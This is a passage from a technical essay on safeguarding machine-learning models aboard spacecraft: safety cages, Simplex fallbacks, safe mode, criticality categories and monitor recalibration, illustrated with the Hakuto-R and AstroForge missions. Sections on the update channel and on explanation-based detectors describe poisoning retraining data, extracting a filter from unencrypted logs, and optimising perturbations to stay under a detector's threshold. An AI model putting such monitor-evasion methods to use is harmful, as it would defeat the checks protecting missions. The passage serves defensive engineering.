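A false alarm usually wastes an operator's time, but it can destroy a spacecraft if software responds by discarding good data. The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023 and published its analysis of the flight data a month later (ispace, 2023). The software involved was a conventional filter, not a learned model, but it made the same kind of comparison as many of the checks above.

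The lander calculated its altitude from its own motion and also measured it with a laser. According to SpaceNews, the two values had agreed earlier in the descent. When the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, the measured altitude rose sharply. To protect the lander from a broken sensor, the filter rejected any measurement too far from the calculated altitude. It classified the sensor as failed and blocked its readings from then on.

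In simplified form, if $z$ is the measured altitude, $\hat z$ the calculated one and $\tau$ the largest difference allowed, such a filter rejects the measurement when

$$\lvert z-\hat z\rvert>\tau$$

The formula can show that the two values disagree, but not which one is wrong. Blocking the sensor's readings also removed the only information mentioned in ispace's account that could have corrected the calculated altitude. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, and its calculated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the ground.

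A better check could have tested whether successive rejected readings were consistent with each other. A broken sensor often sticks at one value or jumps about, whereas a working one that has just passed over a cliff gives readings that change smoothly with the lander's motion. If dozens of rejected readings fit together in this way, the calculated altitude is more likely to be wrong than the sensor. The lander could also have used a terrain map to predict the jump. Both checks can fail, because a faulty sensor with a constant offset also gives smoothly changing readings, and a map is useful only if the lander knows where it is.

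ispace had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. The company had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and it named this as a major contributing factor. The filter's limit thus depended on assumptions about the ground that no longer held on the new approach. Monitors need an operational design domain of their own, and engineers should test them again whenever the mission changes.

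## What the spacecraft does when a monitor raises an alarm

The filter on the Hakuto-R lander could respond to a suspicious altitude reading only by ignoring the sensor for the rest of the descent. If it had ignored the sensor for a few seconds and then checked again, the lander might have corrected its altitude estimate in time. Engineers have to choose these responses before launch, because the spacecraft may have only seconds to act.

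### How a safety cage works

ECSS defines a safety cage as a set of rules that block every path to a catastrophic state. Each rule protects a safety invariant, a condition under which the spacecraft can still avoid the hazard. The rule has to take effect in the warning region, which the spacecraft enters before it reaches a catastrophic state. It can either block a change (an inhibition) or force one (an action).

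One of the handbook's examples is a model that controls the pressure in propellant pipes. Suppose the pipes can withstand 30 bar, the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar per second, the sensor takes a reading once a second, and a relief valve takes 4 seconds to open. The pressure could rise by 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5 bar before the valve opens, so the warning region has to start at 27.5 bar or lower. A slower valve would require a wider warning region, leaving the model a smaller range of pressures to work within.

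Blocking an action is enough only if the spacecraft will stay safe by continuing as it is. Slingerland and Perry give the example of a rule that halts manoeuvres when a spacecraft approaches another. The rule stops the guidance system from speeding up the approach, but a spacecraft that is already drifting toward the other will keep drifting. In that case, the cage must also trigger an action, such as firing the thrusters to back away.

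Engineers work out which rules they need through a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences for the whole system. A model's output can be missing, wrong or late, and its inputs can be too few, out of range or of the wrong type. ECSS suggests treating the model as a closed box, so a team can do much of this work before choosing a network. For each serious failure, the team looks for the intervention that stops the fault from spreading while restricting the model least.

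### The lunar-lander example

The handbook gives the example of a lander whose model estimates the distance to the Moon's surface so that the engines fire at the right time. A conventional algorithm estimates the same distance less precisely. The cage compares the two estimates and checks whether the incoming data resemble the training data, which it could do with an OOD score. A gate then passes one of the estimates to the engine control.

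Take a cage that allows the estimates to differ by 60 metres. If the model gives 1,010 metres and the conventional algorithm gives 1,035, the difference is 25 metres. The data look familiar, so the gate passes on the model's estimate. Over a boulder field unlike any in the training data, the model gives 1,180 metres and the conventional algorithm again gives 1,035. The difference is now 145 metres, and the gate passes on the conventional estimate. A reasonable set of rules for the gate would be:

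| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates agree | Use the model | Use the conventional estimate, which costs little precision |
| Estimates disagree | Consult a third source, or favour the conventional estimate | Use the conventional estimate |

The hardest case is when the AI model and the conventional algorithm disagree over familiar data, because either could be wrong. ECSS suggests preferring the conventional algorithm by default, cross-checking with a camera, or taking a vote among three instruments.

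Braking late is much worse than braking early. Suppose the lander is falling at 60 metres per second at a height of 900 metres, and its engine, at the planned thrust, reduces the speed by 2 metres per second every second. It needs $60^2/(2\times2)=900$ metres to stop, so it has to start braking now. If the estimated height is 100 metres too high, the engine starts at 800 metres, by which time gravity has raised the speed to 62.6 metres per second. The lander hits the ground at

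$$\sqrt{62.6^2-2\times2\times800}\approx27\text{ metres per second,}$$

or nearly 100 kilometres per hour. If the estimate is 100 metres too low, the lander stops about 180 metres above the ground. It can descend the rest of the way at 5 metres per second in 36 seconds. The whole manoeuvre takes about half as much fuel again as planned, which a lander with a good reserve can afford.

The two ispace landing failures illustrate both errors. The first lander in effect braked too early. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) gives a final speed at which descending the remaining 5 kilometres would have taken more than 83 minutes, far longer than any reasonable fuel reserve would last.

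ispace's second lunar lander braked too late in June 2025. ispace (2025) traced the failure to an anomaly in the laser rangefinder, which gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile (800 metres) from the ground (Sookdeo, 2025, *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*). Physics World's *Japan's ispace suffers second lunar landing failure* reports that the lander could not slow down enough. A gate would not have helped if both of its estimates had relied on that rangefinder.

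### Choosing a response

Switching to another estimate is one of several ways to respond to an alarm:

| Response | Suitable when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the output | The system can do without one answer | Another component needs a value |
| Use a fallback | A simpler method can do the job | The fallback relies on the same faulty part |
| Vote | Three or more independent estimates exist | Two of them share an error |
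| Wait for the ground | The situation stays stable | The spacecraft has to act before a reply arrives |
| Enter safe mode | The spacecraft is safe without doing its task | Survival depends on finishing a manoeuvre |

The software can discard a cloud filter's output and simply keep the picture, but it has to replace an attitude controller's output. If it repeats the last torque, say 0.001 newton-metres on a small satellite with a moment of inertia of 0.05 kg·m², the satellite's rotation rate will rise by more than 11 degrees per second in ten seconds. A torque of zero is safer for a short time, since it leaves the rotation rate unchanged.

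*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common fallback design, the Simplex architecture. When a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, a switch transfers control from the complex, unverified controller to a verified backup. In an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, for example, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

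In the traditional design, the backup then keeps control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can return control to a neural network and retrain it. But if control returns too readily, the gate could switch back and forth with every new reading when the lander's two estimates differ by about 60 metres. Engineers can avoid this by setting a stricter condition for returning control, such as a difference below 30 metres for ten readings in a row.

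A spacecraft can wait for instructions from the ground when delay does no harm, as when a rover is standing still. But the rover needs a way to decide when to ask. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes KnowNo, a method that keeps a set of candidate next steps. Engineers calibrate it on held-out scenarios so that the set contains a correct step with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set contains only one step, the robot takes it; otherwise, it asks for help. The guarantee covers the choice of step in scenarios like those used for calibration, not physical surprises such as a slipping wheel.

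A spacecraft can also try milder responses before drastic ones. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes four plans, from mildest to most drastic. Plan A is the main controller, and Plan B is a filter that corrects the controller's commands whenever they would break a safety limit. Plan C is a backup controller that takes the spacecraft to an elliptical path where it can safely remain. Plan D is a safe mode that points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at Earth.

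### Safe mode in orbit and during a landing

Safe mode suits an orbiting satellite because the satellite stays in orbit without doing anything. If its panels face the Sun and its radio works, operators can take days to find the fault, and the main loss is observing time. NASA requires a spacecraft to detect and respond to further faults even in safe mode. An operator's mistake may have put it there, and it should still be able to survive one real fault while it waits.

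A lander has no such stable state. If the lander in the example shut down its engine at 900 metres and turned its panels to the Sun, it would hit the ground 13 seconds later at 81 metres per second. A probe that entered safe mode instead of braking into orbit would fly past the planet. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) therefore exempts critical events from the rule that fault protection should put a spacecraft in a safe state where it can receive commands. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines these events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, such as orbit insertion and parachute deployment.

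During a critical event, the fallback has to complete the task, even if it performs less well. Russia's Soyuz capsule can return to Earth on a simpler ballistic path if its main attitude control fails. NASA cites this as an example of a backup that works differently from the primary system. An onboard model used for landing needs a similar fallback, and engineers may have to disable the automatic switch to safe mode during the landing.

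Shutting down a model can also erase its progress on a request. On the BUPT satellites, a vision-language model heated its processor from 45 °C to the shutdown limit of 55 °C in 48 seconds, but some requests needed several minutes. Li and colleagues describe a program that saves the model's progress so it can resume after the power returns. The satellites completed most requests with this program, but none when the model had to start again each time.

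### How much protection a model needs

Engineers cannot afford a second sensor and a verified backup for every model. European space projects divide software into four criticality categories, from A, the most critical, to D. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether something else can compensate for it, such as a hardware safeguard, another program or an operating procedure. ECSS applies the same scheme to machine learning:

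| Worst effect of a failure | Category without a safeguard | Category with a safeguard | Category of software that serves as the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B | A |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D | C |
| Minor degradation | D | D | – |

The handbook rates the lander's crash as probably critical, so the distance model is in category B if it works alone. With a cage, the model moves to category C and the cage's software is in category B. The stricter development requirements then apply to the cage, a conventional program that engineers know how to verify, rather than to the neural network. If the failure were catastrophic, a software cage would be in category A. The handbook's guidance on machine learning excludes that category, so the cage would have to be conventional software.

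Slingerland and Perry instead place each model in a cube whose axes are mission criticality, algorithm complexity and level of autonomy. If a short formula and a network with 840 million parameters do the same job, they fall in the same European category, but the network ranks much higher on complexity. Autonomy affects the European category only indirectly, for example when an operator's check counts as a safeguard.

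The cube has no thresholds, and having a backup does not lower a model's place in it, so a project cannot use it to determine which software rules to follow. It is more useful for deciding how to divide testing effort among models in the same category.

### Whether one learned model should check another

ECSS advises engineers not to "mitigate ML with more ML." A second learned model adds ways to fail, and conventional components are easier to qualify for flight. The two models may also fail on the same inputs. Suppose a pose estimator is badly wrong on 1 percent of pictures, and a learned monitor misses 10 percent of errors on average. If the monitor misses this estimator's errors at the same rate, 0.1 percent of pictures lead to an undetected error. If engineers trained both models on the same renderings, the monitor might miss 60 percent of the estimator's errors, raising the figure to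 0.6 percent.

This advice is hard to apply to images because no simple rule describes a valid one. A program can reject a frame that is entirely black, but it cannot list every arrangement of pixels that shows a satellite in usable light. Slingerland and Perry's suggestions for detecting unfamiliar inputs include autoencoders and ensembles, both of which are learned. The handbook itself recommends checking whether data resemble the training set, and for images that check usually relies on features from a neural network.

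*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup controller can be a neural network. In designs of this kind, software calculates where a proposed command would lead if the backup took over afterwards. If the whole path is safe, the software accepts the command and stores the path. Otherwise the vehicle continues along the last safe path it stored. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft despite sometimes producing unsafe commands.

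This is good evidence that a learned controller can be safe when conventional software checks it. It is weaker evidence for learned image monitors, because the software needs to know where the vehicle is. If a camera model supplies the wrong position, the software will calculate a safe path from the wrong starting point.

For cameras, a sensible compromise is to let a learned monitor take a model out of use but never put it back. If the monitor misses an error, the spacecraft is then no worse off than it would be without one, as long as nobody has weakened the conventional checks because of the monitor. A false alarm switches the spacecraft to its fallback, which is harmless for a cloud filter but risky for a lander with a poor fallback.

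### How the cage itself can fail

A cage that is too tight rejects good outputs, as Hakuto-R's filter did, and one that is too loose lets dangerous errors through. In the lander example, let $\tau$ be the allowed difference between the two estimates, $e$ the largest normal error of the conventional algorithm, $m$ that of the model, and $d$ the largest error that the lander can survive. If both normal errors occur in opposite directions, the estimates differ by $e+m$, so a smaller $\tau$ would cause false alarms. A model error as large as $\tau+e$ can go unnoticed, so this sum must not exceed $d$. Together,

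$$e+m\le\tau\le d-e$$

Suppose the lander can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared at full thrust. It could then start braking up to 109 metres late and still stop, or about 100 metres late after allowing for the software's reaction time. With $e=30$ and $m=10$, the limit has to be between 40 and 70 metres, so the 60 metres used above is acceptable. If the conventional algorithm's error were 50 metres, the limit would have to be at least 60 and at most 50, which is impossible. Adjusting the cage could not fix this, so the lander would need a better fallback or a stronger engine.

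A failure in shared hardware can disable the model and its backup together. NASA gives the example of backup systems that all receive power through one conduit. If two computers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing during a mission, both will fail in about one mission out of a million. If they also share a cable with a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking, the cable is about 100 times more likely to disable both computers than two independent failures are. For category B software, ECSS suggests limiting the power supplies, memory and data connections that the model and the cage share.

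Switching to the fallback can also be dangerous. ECSS warns that a spacecraft may pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe one. For example, a satellite turning toward its safe attitude might sweep a sensitive camera across the Sun. The switch must also happen early enough for the backup to work. At full thrust, the lander falling at 60 metres per second needs 720 metres to stop, so switching at 600 metres is too late even if the backup's estimate is perfect.

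### Separating recommendations from authority

Two proposals from 2026 would separate a model's advice from the authority to act on it. Li and colleagues want high-impact actions to pass a "verify-before-act" step when supervision from the ground is delayed. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar separation for satellites that use a model to decide which images to send to Earth.

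A model that chooses which pictures to keep can discard the evidence of its own failures, as the cloud filter did with snowfields. Geng and colleagues therefore reserve some storage for pictures selected without the model. When the inputs change and the model's behaviour also looks inconsistent, the satellite saves more of these pictures without waiting for proof of an error. Operators can reverse this change, so a false alarm does little harm.

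Suppose the model suppresses 2 percent of pictures that it should have kept. A random sample of five pictures has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has about a 45 percent chance.

After an alarm, an onboard AI agent looks for the cause and proposes a response, but fixed rules determine whether the satellite may carry it out. If the evidence is insufficient, the rules postpone the decision. The ground team prepares any new model, which gets control over the pictures only through a staged release, as with other updates.

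In a case study with satellite pictures of disasters, this system delivered 14.3 percent more critical pictures than a simpler rule-based system with the same downlink. The result is encouraging, but a single illustrative study does not show how the agent would behave in orbit.

The separation is easiest when there is time to check a plan on Earth. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes how NASA used Anthropic's language model Claude to help plan activities for the Perseverance rover. The team checked the plan in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, before sending it to Mars.

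*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) argues for moving authority from the ground to onboard intelligence, because communication often becomes much slower during an anomaly, as it did on the Galileo and Deep Space 1 probes. This limits the ground's help when the spacecraft most needs it. But onboard authority can also rest with fixed rules, which work without a radio link and are a better choice than a learned model for any fault that engineers foresaw.

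The two positions conflict only when no rule fits and the spacecraft cannot safely wait. In that case, a model's untested proposal may be better than doing nothing, and the spacecraft could at least simulate it on board before carrying it out.

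## How the four requirements support and obstruct one another

A safety cage can respond to an alarm within seconds, but it doesn't remove the underlying fault. Operators need all four properties to do that, and work on one can make another worse.

### The repair loop

Suppose again that the cloud filter discards clear pictures of snowfields. The monitor flags some of these pictures, and the satellite saves them with the filter's scores and version. Replaying them through the filter on the ground rules out corrupted memory as the cause. People label the pictures, and the team retrains the filter, tests it on old and new scenes, and calculates a new alarm threshold. The satellite receives the new filter and threshold together, and the monitor starts checking the new filter.

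Without the monitor, the operators could mistake a shortage of polar pictures for bad weather all winter. Without the log, they could spend weeks labelling pictures and uploading a new filter while a badly set camera went on overexposing the snow. If they couldn't change the model, they could only switch the filter off, and cloudy pictures would fill the radio link again.

If the filter lacks robustness, the loop still works but can't keep up. When new kinds of failure appear at an average rate $\lambda$ and each takes an average time $W$ to repair, the average number of unrepaired failures is

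$$L=\lambda W$$

If a repair takes 20 days and a new failure occurs every 60 days, the average number of open faults is one third, so most of the time there is nothing to repair. If a new failure occurs every 10 days, the satellite has two open faults on average, and the team is rarely caught up.

The loop also works only if the mission lasts longer than a repair takes. A lander's descent takes minutes, so its records can only help the next lander. On a longer mission, the spacecraft itself can be updated. After CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft that tests navigation near the Moon, completed its primary mission, Advanced Space uploaded SigmaZero, a machine-learning model that classifies navigation anomalies (Advanced Space, 2024). A monitor can therefore be added by an update, which helps when a kind of fault becomes apparent only in flight.

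### The update channel as a way in

A channel for corrections can also deliver a poisoned model. Suppose each update has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a malicious change that the team's checks miss. A team that updates once a year then runs a 0.1 percent risk a year, while one that updates every week runs a risk of

$$1-0.999^{52}\approx5\%$$

The weekly schedule may still be better for a ship detector when opponents keep changing their camouflage, but it adds little for a crater classifier.

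The repair loop gives attackers a less obvious opening, because the monitor helps select the training data. The camera records 86,400 pictures a day, and the monitor flags about 91 of them. If an attacker stages ten manipulated scenes, they make up about 0.01 percent of all the pictures. But if the monitor flags all ten and the team retrains only on flagged pictures, they make up about a tenth of the training set. Adding 900 randomly chosen pictures reduces that share to 1 percent but uses 900 megabytes of downlink. The team can also limit how many training pictures come from any one place, which needs no extra downlink and would force the attacker to work at many sites.

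Logs can also help an attacker, because anyone with a suitable antenna can collect the inputs and scores that a satellite transmits without encryption. A filter that computes a weighted sum of three measurements has four unknowns, the three weights and a constant. An attacker can usually solve for these from four logged pictures, and then knows exactly which change would fool the filter. Copying a neural network would take far more pictures, but an attacker can still use each logged score to check whether a trial pattern is working. Operators need the scores, so encrypting the log is better than leaving them out.

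### Recalibrating the monitor

A monitor that worked well with the old model can work badly after an update. Suppose the monitor's scores for ordinary pictures follow a bell curve, and engineers set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so that 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures cross it. If the scores are about one standard deviation higher with the new model, 2 percent of ordinary pictures cross the same threshold. False alarms then rise from 86 a day to about 1,700, and fewer than one alarm in 300 is real.

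Operators would notice that within hours. A shift in the opposite direction is more dangerous because it would look like an improvement, with false alarms falling to one or two a day. But if the scores of unfamiliar pictures shifted by the same amount, the detection rate would fall from 95 percent to about 73 percent. The team therefore has to test the monitor with the new model on stored pictures, both ordinary and unfamiliar.

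The amount of recalibration an update requires depends on which part of the model changes. If the team retrains only the last layer, the features that enter it stay the same, so a Mahalanobis monitor based on those features needs no adjustment. The energy score needs recalibration because it uses the retrained layer's output. A change deeper in the network also alters the features, so the Mahalanobis monitor needs a new covariance matrix. For 256 features, sending this matrix takes about 16 seconds at 64 kilobits per second, even though it is symmetric and the team needs to send only half of it. The low-rank update with 8,000 parameters takes only 4 seconds, so the monitor's data can take longer to send than the model update.

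### Robust training and hidden changes

Training a model on varied conditions can make a monitor less sensitive to those conditions. Suppose the average brightness of a satellite's pictures normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. To make the cloud filter more robust, engineers add artificial brightness variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training pictures. Later the camera begins to fail, and its pictures darken by 0.2. A monitor that used the original pictures as its reference would almost certainly flag this change of four standard deviations, but relative to the varied training set the change is only about one standard deviation, which looks ordinary.

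If the filter still classifies the darker pictures correctly, the monitor should accept them. But the operators also want to know that the camera is failing, and for that the monitor can compare recent pictures with the original ones, before the artificial variation was added. This works for brightness itself, but perhaps not for the network's internal features, because a network that has learned to ignore brightness may produce nearly the same features for dark and bright pictures. A brightness histogram, or features from an early layer, would still show the darkening.

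Robust training could also improve a monitor, because harmless changes in lighting would then cause fewer false alarms. Which effect is larger probably depends on the network and the kind of change. Engineers could test this by training the same network with and without varied lighting, setting both monitors to the same false-alarm rate, and comparing how many new objects and damaged pictures each detects.

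### Explanations as attack detectors

An explanation of a model's output can expose a manipulated image if it shows that the output depends on parts of the image that should not matter. When one spacecraft approaches another, its estimate of the target's position should depend mainly on the pixels that show the target. If the explanation attributes most of the estimate to empty sky, either the model has learned something odd or somebody has altered the image.

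In the model that adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, a pixel's Shapley value is its weight times how far the pixel is from its usual value. Suppose 2,000 pixels show the target and 8,000 show the background. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 1, and 0.8 of that comes from the background. A detector that rejects any picture whose background contributes more than 0.1 would easily catch this attack.

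An attacker who knows the rule can work around it. By changing all the target's pixels but only enough of the background to contribute 0.1, they still move the score by 0.3. If they can change the target's pixels by 0.02 instead, the score moves by 0.5. The detector makes the attack weaker without preventing it. More generally, if $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $\varepsilon$ the largest change they can make, $s$ the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker looks for

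$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \text{error}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x+\delta)\le\tau$$

A mission needs to know the largest error that satisfies both conditions. A detector can catch close to 100 percent of attacks that ignore it, but that rate doesn't measure how well it would work against an opponent who has studied it. In a docking manoeuvre, a detector that can be evaded is still useful if the largest undetected error is 2 centimetres, whereas an error of 2 metres gives the attacker enough room to cause a collision.

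The detector also has to tolerate harmless changes in the background. When the bright Earth moves behind the target, thousands of pixels change together, and their total contribution may exceed the limit without any attack. At one picture a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would give 36 alarms during a one-hour approach. The response to an alarm therefore has to be mild, such as holding position until another sensor confirms the distance.

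Time is also a limit, because software that estimates Shapley values from 200 altered copies of a picture needs 200 passes through the model. With Church and Nikolian's pose estimator, that would take about 27 seconds at 32 watts, during which a spacecraft closing at 0.1 metres per second would move 2.7 metres. A saliency map is more practical because it takes about as long as three ordinary passes, or 0.4 seconds, but an attacker with a copy of the model could optimise against it more easily.

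### Competition for radio time, memory and power

Records, updates, tests and monitors all use resources that the mission needs for its own work. Suppose a satellite has five ten-minute contacts a day and sends data down at one megabit per second. That gives it 375 megabytes a day, or 375 pictures of one megabyte each:

| Use of the downlink | Megabytes a day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that the monitor flags | 91 | 24% |
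| Random sample of pictures that the filter rejected | 30 | 8% |
| Telemetry and logs | 10 | 3% |
| Left for the mission | 244 | 65% |

A third of the link is a large share, but the satellite can reduce it by sending small previews and transmitting a full picture only on request. The badly calibrated monitor's 1,700 false alarms a day would need more than four days of downlink, so either the mission pictures or the alarms would have to wait. A fixed daily limit on flagged pictures protects the mission, provided the satellite still reports how many alarms it raised.

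Memory is tightest on control boards. The weights between InnoCube's hidden layers fill about 33 kilobytes at four bytes each. Running a second version in shadow mode doubles that, and ten minutes of telemetry from 16 channels adds 38 kilobytes. Together these use about 40 percent of the board's 256 kilobytes, not counting a monitor or the rest of the flight software.

Available power varies during each orbit. Li and colleagues argue that a satellite's usable computing capacity depends on sunlight, battery charge and recent heating, so they want onboard software to check measurements and forecasts of all three before it accepts a job. Such a scheduler should treat a model and its monitor as one job. Otherwise, it might drop the monitor whenever the battery ran low and leave the model running unchecked. Transmitting logs uses energy as well as bandwidth, and Wang points out that fast radio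 transmission can draw considerable power.

Most explanations should be computed on the ground for the same reason. If the satellite ran the large pose estimator 200 times to explain each of 91 flagged pictures, it would use about 22 watt-hours a day, enough to run a 5-watt device for more than four hours. Computers on the ground can do the same calculation from the logged pictures.

### When the unfamiliar picture is the discovery

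The most valuable picture from a science mission may be an unfamiliar one, but an image filter that discards whatever it doesn't recognise would remove it. The networks that Ekelund and colleagues trained for the Magnetospheric Multiscale mission carry a related risk, because nobody can list a region of space as a recording target before it is discovered. The networks would give a new kind of structure one of the existing labels, and the spacecraft might record it only coarsely.

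The remedy is to have each alarm trigger two separate decisions, one to rely less on the model's output and one to give the original data a higher priority for storage. A monitor with mostly false alarms is then acceptable, because scientists who spend one minute on each of the 91 pictures flagged in a day can find nearly all of the five unfamiliar ones in an hour and a half. The same monitor would be close to useless for emergency alerts.

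Many of the pictures that score as most unusual will still be worthless. A frame full of glare or radiation hits can score higher than a new type of rock, so storage reserved for the highest-scoring pictures could fill up with such frames. Instrument checks can remove some of them. The software can also group similar pictures and send down one from each group. A brief event, such as a plume of gas, may change between pictures in the same group, and a single picture would not show this, so the spacecraft should keep the full series until someone has looked at the sample.

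Retraining creates another conflict. Once the team adds the new phenomenon to the training set, the monitor no longer flags it as unusual and stops saving it. Engineers would consider this a successful repair, but it would deprive scientists of further examples. The team therefore has to add the phenomenon to the training data and the list of targets at the same time. Robust training can also cause the system to miss discoveries, because a model that has learned to ignore short bright streaks as sensor noise may also ignore meteors.

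### A filter, a lander and Autonomy-1

How much each requirement matters depends on whether anyone can still intervene after something goes wrong. AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, is planning a mission in which nobody on Earth could intervene. According to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026), Autonomy-1 is meant to complete its whole mission without any commands from the ground after it separates from the rocket.

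| | Image filter in low orbit | Lunar lander | Autonomy-1, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact during a fault | Several passes a day | Too slow for the final braking | Telemetry to Earth, no commands back |
| Use of the records | Repairing this satellite | Improving the next lander | Improving the next spacecraft |
| Changes to the model | At any time | Until the descent begins | None from the ground after separation |
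| Cost of a wrong output | Usually one picture | Possibly the lander | Possibly the mission |
| Response to unfamiliar data | Keep the picture | Use another estimate and continue | Must come from software on board |

The filter needs only modest robustness if its repair loop works. The lander needs robustness and a good fallback, because no update can reach it in time. Autonomy-1 will be in a similar position to the lander for its entire mission, because engineers will be able to see a fault develop in the telemetry but won't be able to do anything about it.

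Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that an AI system called Solo works on top of a spacecraft's conventional flight software. Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next.

With that many sensors, false alarms become a serious design problem. If Solo checked each sensor separately once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check, it would raise 216 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a chance of about one in 6.5 billion. Solo therefore has to judge sensors together, or respond to most alarms in ways that do no harm, whereas on an ordinary mission operators would dismiss the false alarms.

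The plan also has advantages. A spacecraft that accepts no commands can't obey a forged one, and it doesn't depend on a command getting through. That dependence mattered for AstroForge's Odin spacecraft, which failed in February 2025. Odin's automatic start-up sequence powered on its computers but not its power amplifier, so the company would receive no telemetry until a command switched the amplifier on. According to AstroForge's *odin learnings*, during the first pass over a ground station the company's own carrier signal may have leaked across frequencies, and an antenna had the wrong polarisation (the orientation of its radio waves). AstroForge had tested the setup on site beforehand and couldn't explain the wrong polarisation.

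Autonomy-1 would have to switch on its own transmitter, which removes this particular trap. But if the transmitter fails, AstroForge will be unable to diagnose the fault or try to fix it. A sensible compromise would be a receiver that accepts only one command, a signed instruction to hand control from Solo to the conventional software. The mission could still succeed without using it. Leaving out the receiver altogether would save some mass and remove a path for attack, but it would also remove the simplest remedy for a fault in Solo.

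Before Autonomy-1, AstroForge intends to test Solo on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft meant to photograph an asteroid and possibly try to land on it. Solo will run in shadow mode there, while engineers remain in control. In September the plan was to launch DeepSpace-2 at the end of 2026 with IM-3, a lunar mission by Intuitive Machines, but IM-3 has since been delayed. Zacks' *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives March or April 2027 as the target for IM-3, and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* gives the same months for the lunar satellite IM-3 will carry. DeepSpace-2 will presumably be delayed too, unless it changes rockets.

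The delay matters because Autonomy-1 is also due to launch in 2027, on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. If both missions launch on schedule, AstroForge may have little time to learn from the shadow test, or none if Nova launches early in the year. First flights of new rockets are often delayed, which could restore the gap between the missions. AstroForge would do better to make the DeepSpace-2 results a condition for launching Autonomy-1 than to rely on Nova being late.

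The most informative result from DeepSpace-2 would be a count of the decisions on which Solo and the engineers disagreed, with a judgement of who was right in each case. A successful Autonomy-1 would prove that such a mission is possible but would be little evidence that the design is reliable, because even a design that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first flight.

### How quickly to hand over control

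The main argument for moving faster is that operators can't supervise a growing number of spacecraft in the traditional way. Clubic reports that about a hundred people, working in eight-hour shifts, analysed data and made decisions for OSIRIS-REx, the NASA probe that reached the asteroid Bennu in 2018. AstroForge argues that this becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, makes a similar argument about large satellite constellations and asks whether the industry will let AI help.

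Suppose a constellation has 10,000 satellites, and each has one anomaly a month that takes an operator half an hour to handle. The anomalies alone would require about 21 eight-hour shifts every day. If onboard software could safely resolve 90 percent of them, about two shifts would be enough. Rules that required a person to approve each response would keep the workload high, and some satellites would wait longer for help.

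For some faults, human approval isn't possible. When a vehicle returns through the atmosphere, the hot plasma around it can cut off communication. The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* describes a Californian start-up that developed its INTELLACT software for this blackout. If one side of the vehicle overheats, nobody on the ground can see it in time. The company now wants to use the software on satellites, where operators would set the mission's goals but no longer approve each step.

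These advocates have a commercial interest in autonomy, and demand for their products is not yet as strong as their argument suggests. In Orbit Aerospace has won early-stage research awards but hasn't announced a commercial customer. It plans to introduce INTELLACT in shadow mode in the first quarter of 2027, so it evidently doesn't regard that precaution as an unreasonable delay.

Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, takes the opposing view that existing safeguards are already too weak. Camp argues that AI models cope badly with unprecedented events, which are common in space, and that human experts should make the final decisions. This rule suits a satellite that can wait in safe mode, but not a descending lander or a vehicle in a plasma blackout. In those cases, the only useful decision humans can make is which fallback to choose beforehand.

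Recent flights give more specific reasons for caution. When AFRL tested a neural network that controlled a CubeSat's orientation, it also tried two safeguards. A "watchdog" was meant to detect when the network approached situations that engineers had not verified, so that a backup could take over. "Guardrails" were meant to intervene when the satellite came near a safety limit. Both ran only in shadow mode, so they could not act on the satellite while the network controlled its orientation.

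The team did not let the guardrails intervene because an untested guardrail could have interrupted a healthy network, and they wanted to see how the guardrails would respond first. As a result, the flight can't show that the guardrails would have taken over successfully. InnoCube's safety cage could intervene but never had to. Neither flight therefore tested the transfer of control away from a failing network, which is the step a safety case for a learned controller depends on most.

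More autonomy may also make that step harder to verify. Wang's comparison of constellation designs rates groups of satellites that coordinate their own actions as very high in fault tolerance, because others can take over when one fails, but also very high in verification complexity. It rates a single satellite with its own onboard model as "moderate" for both. The ratings are qualitative, but they fit the wider pattern that the systems that could best manage without operators take the most work to test.

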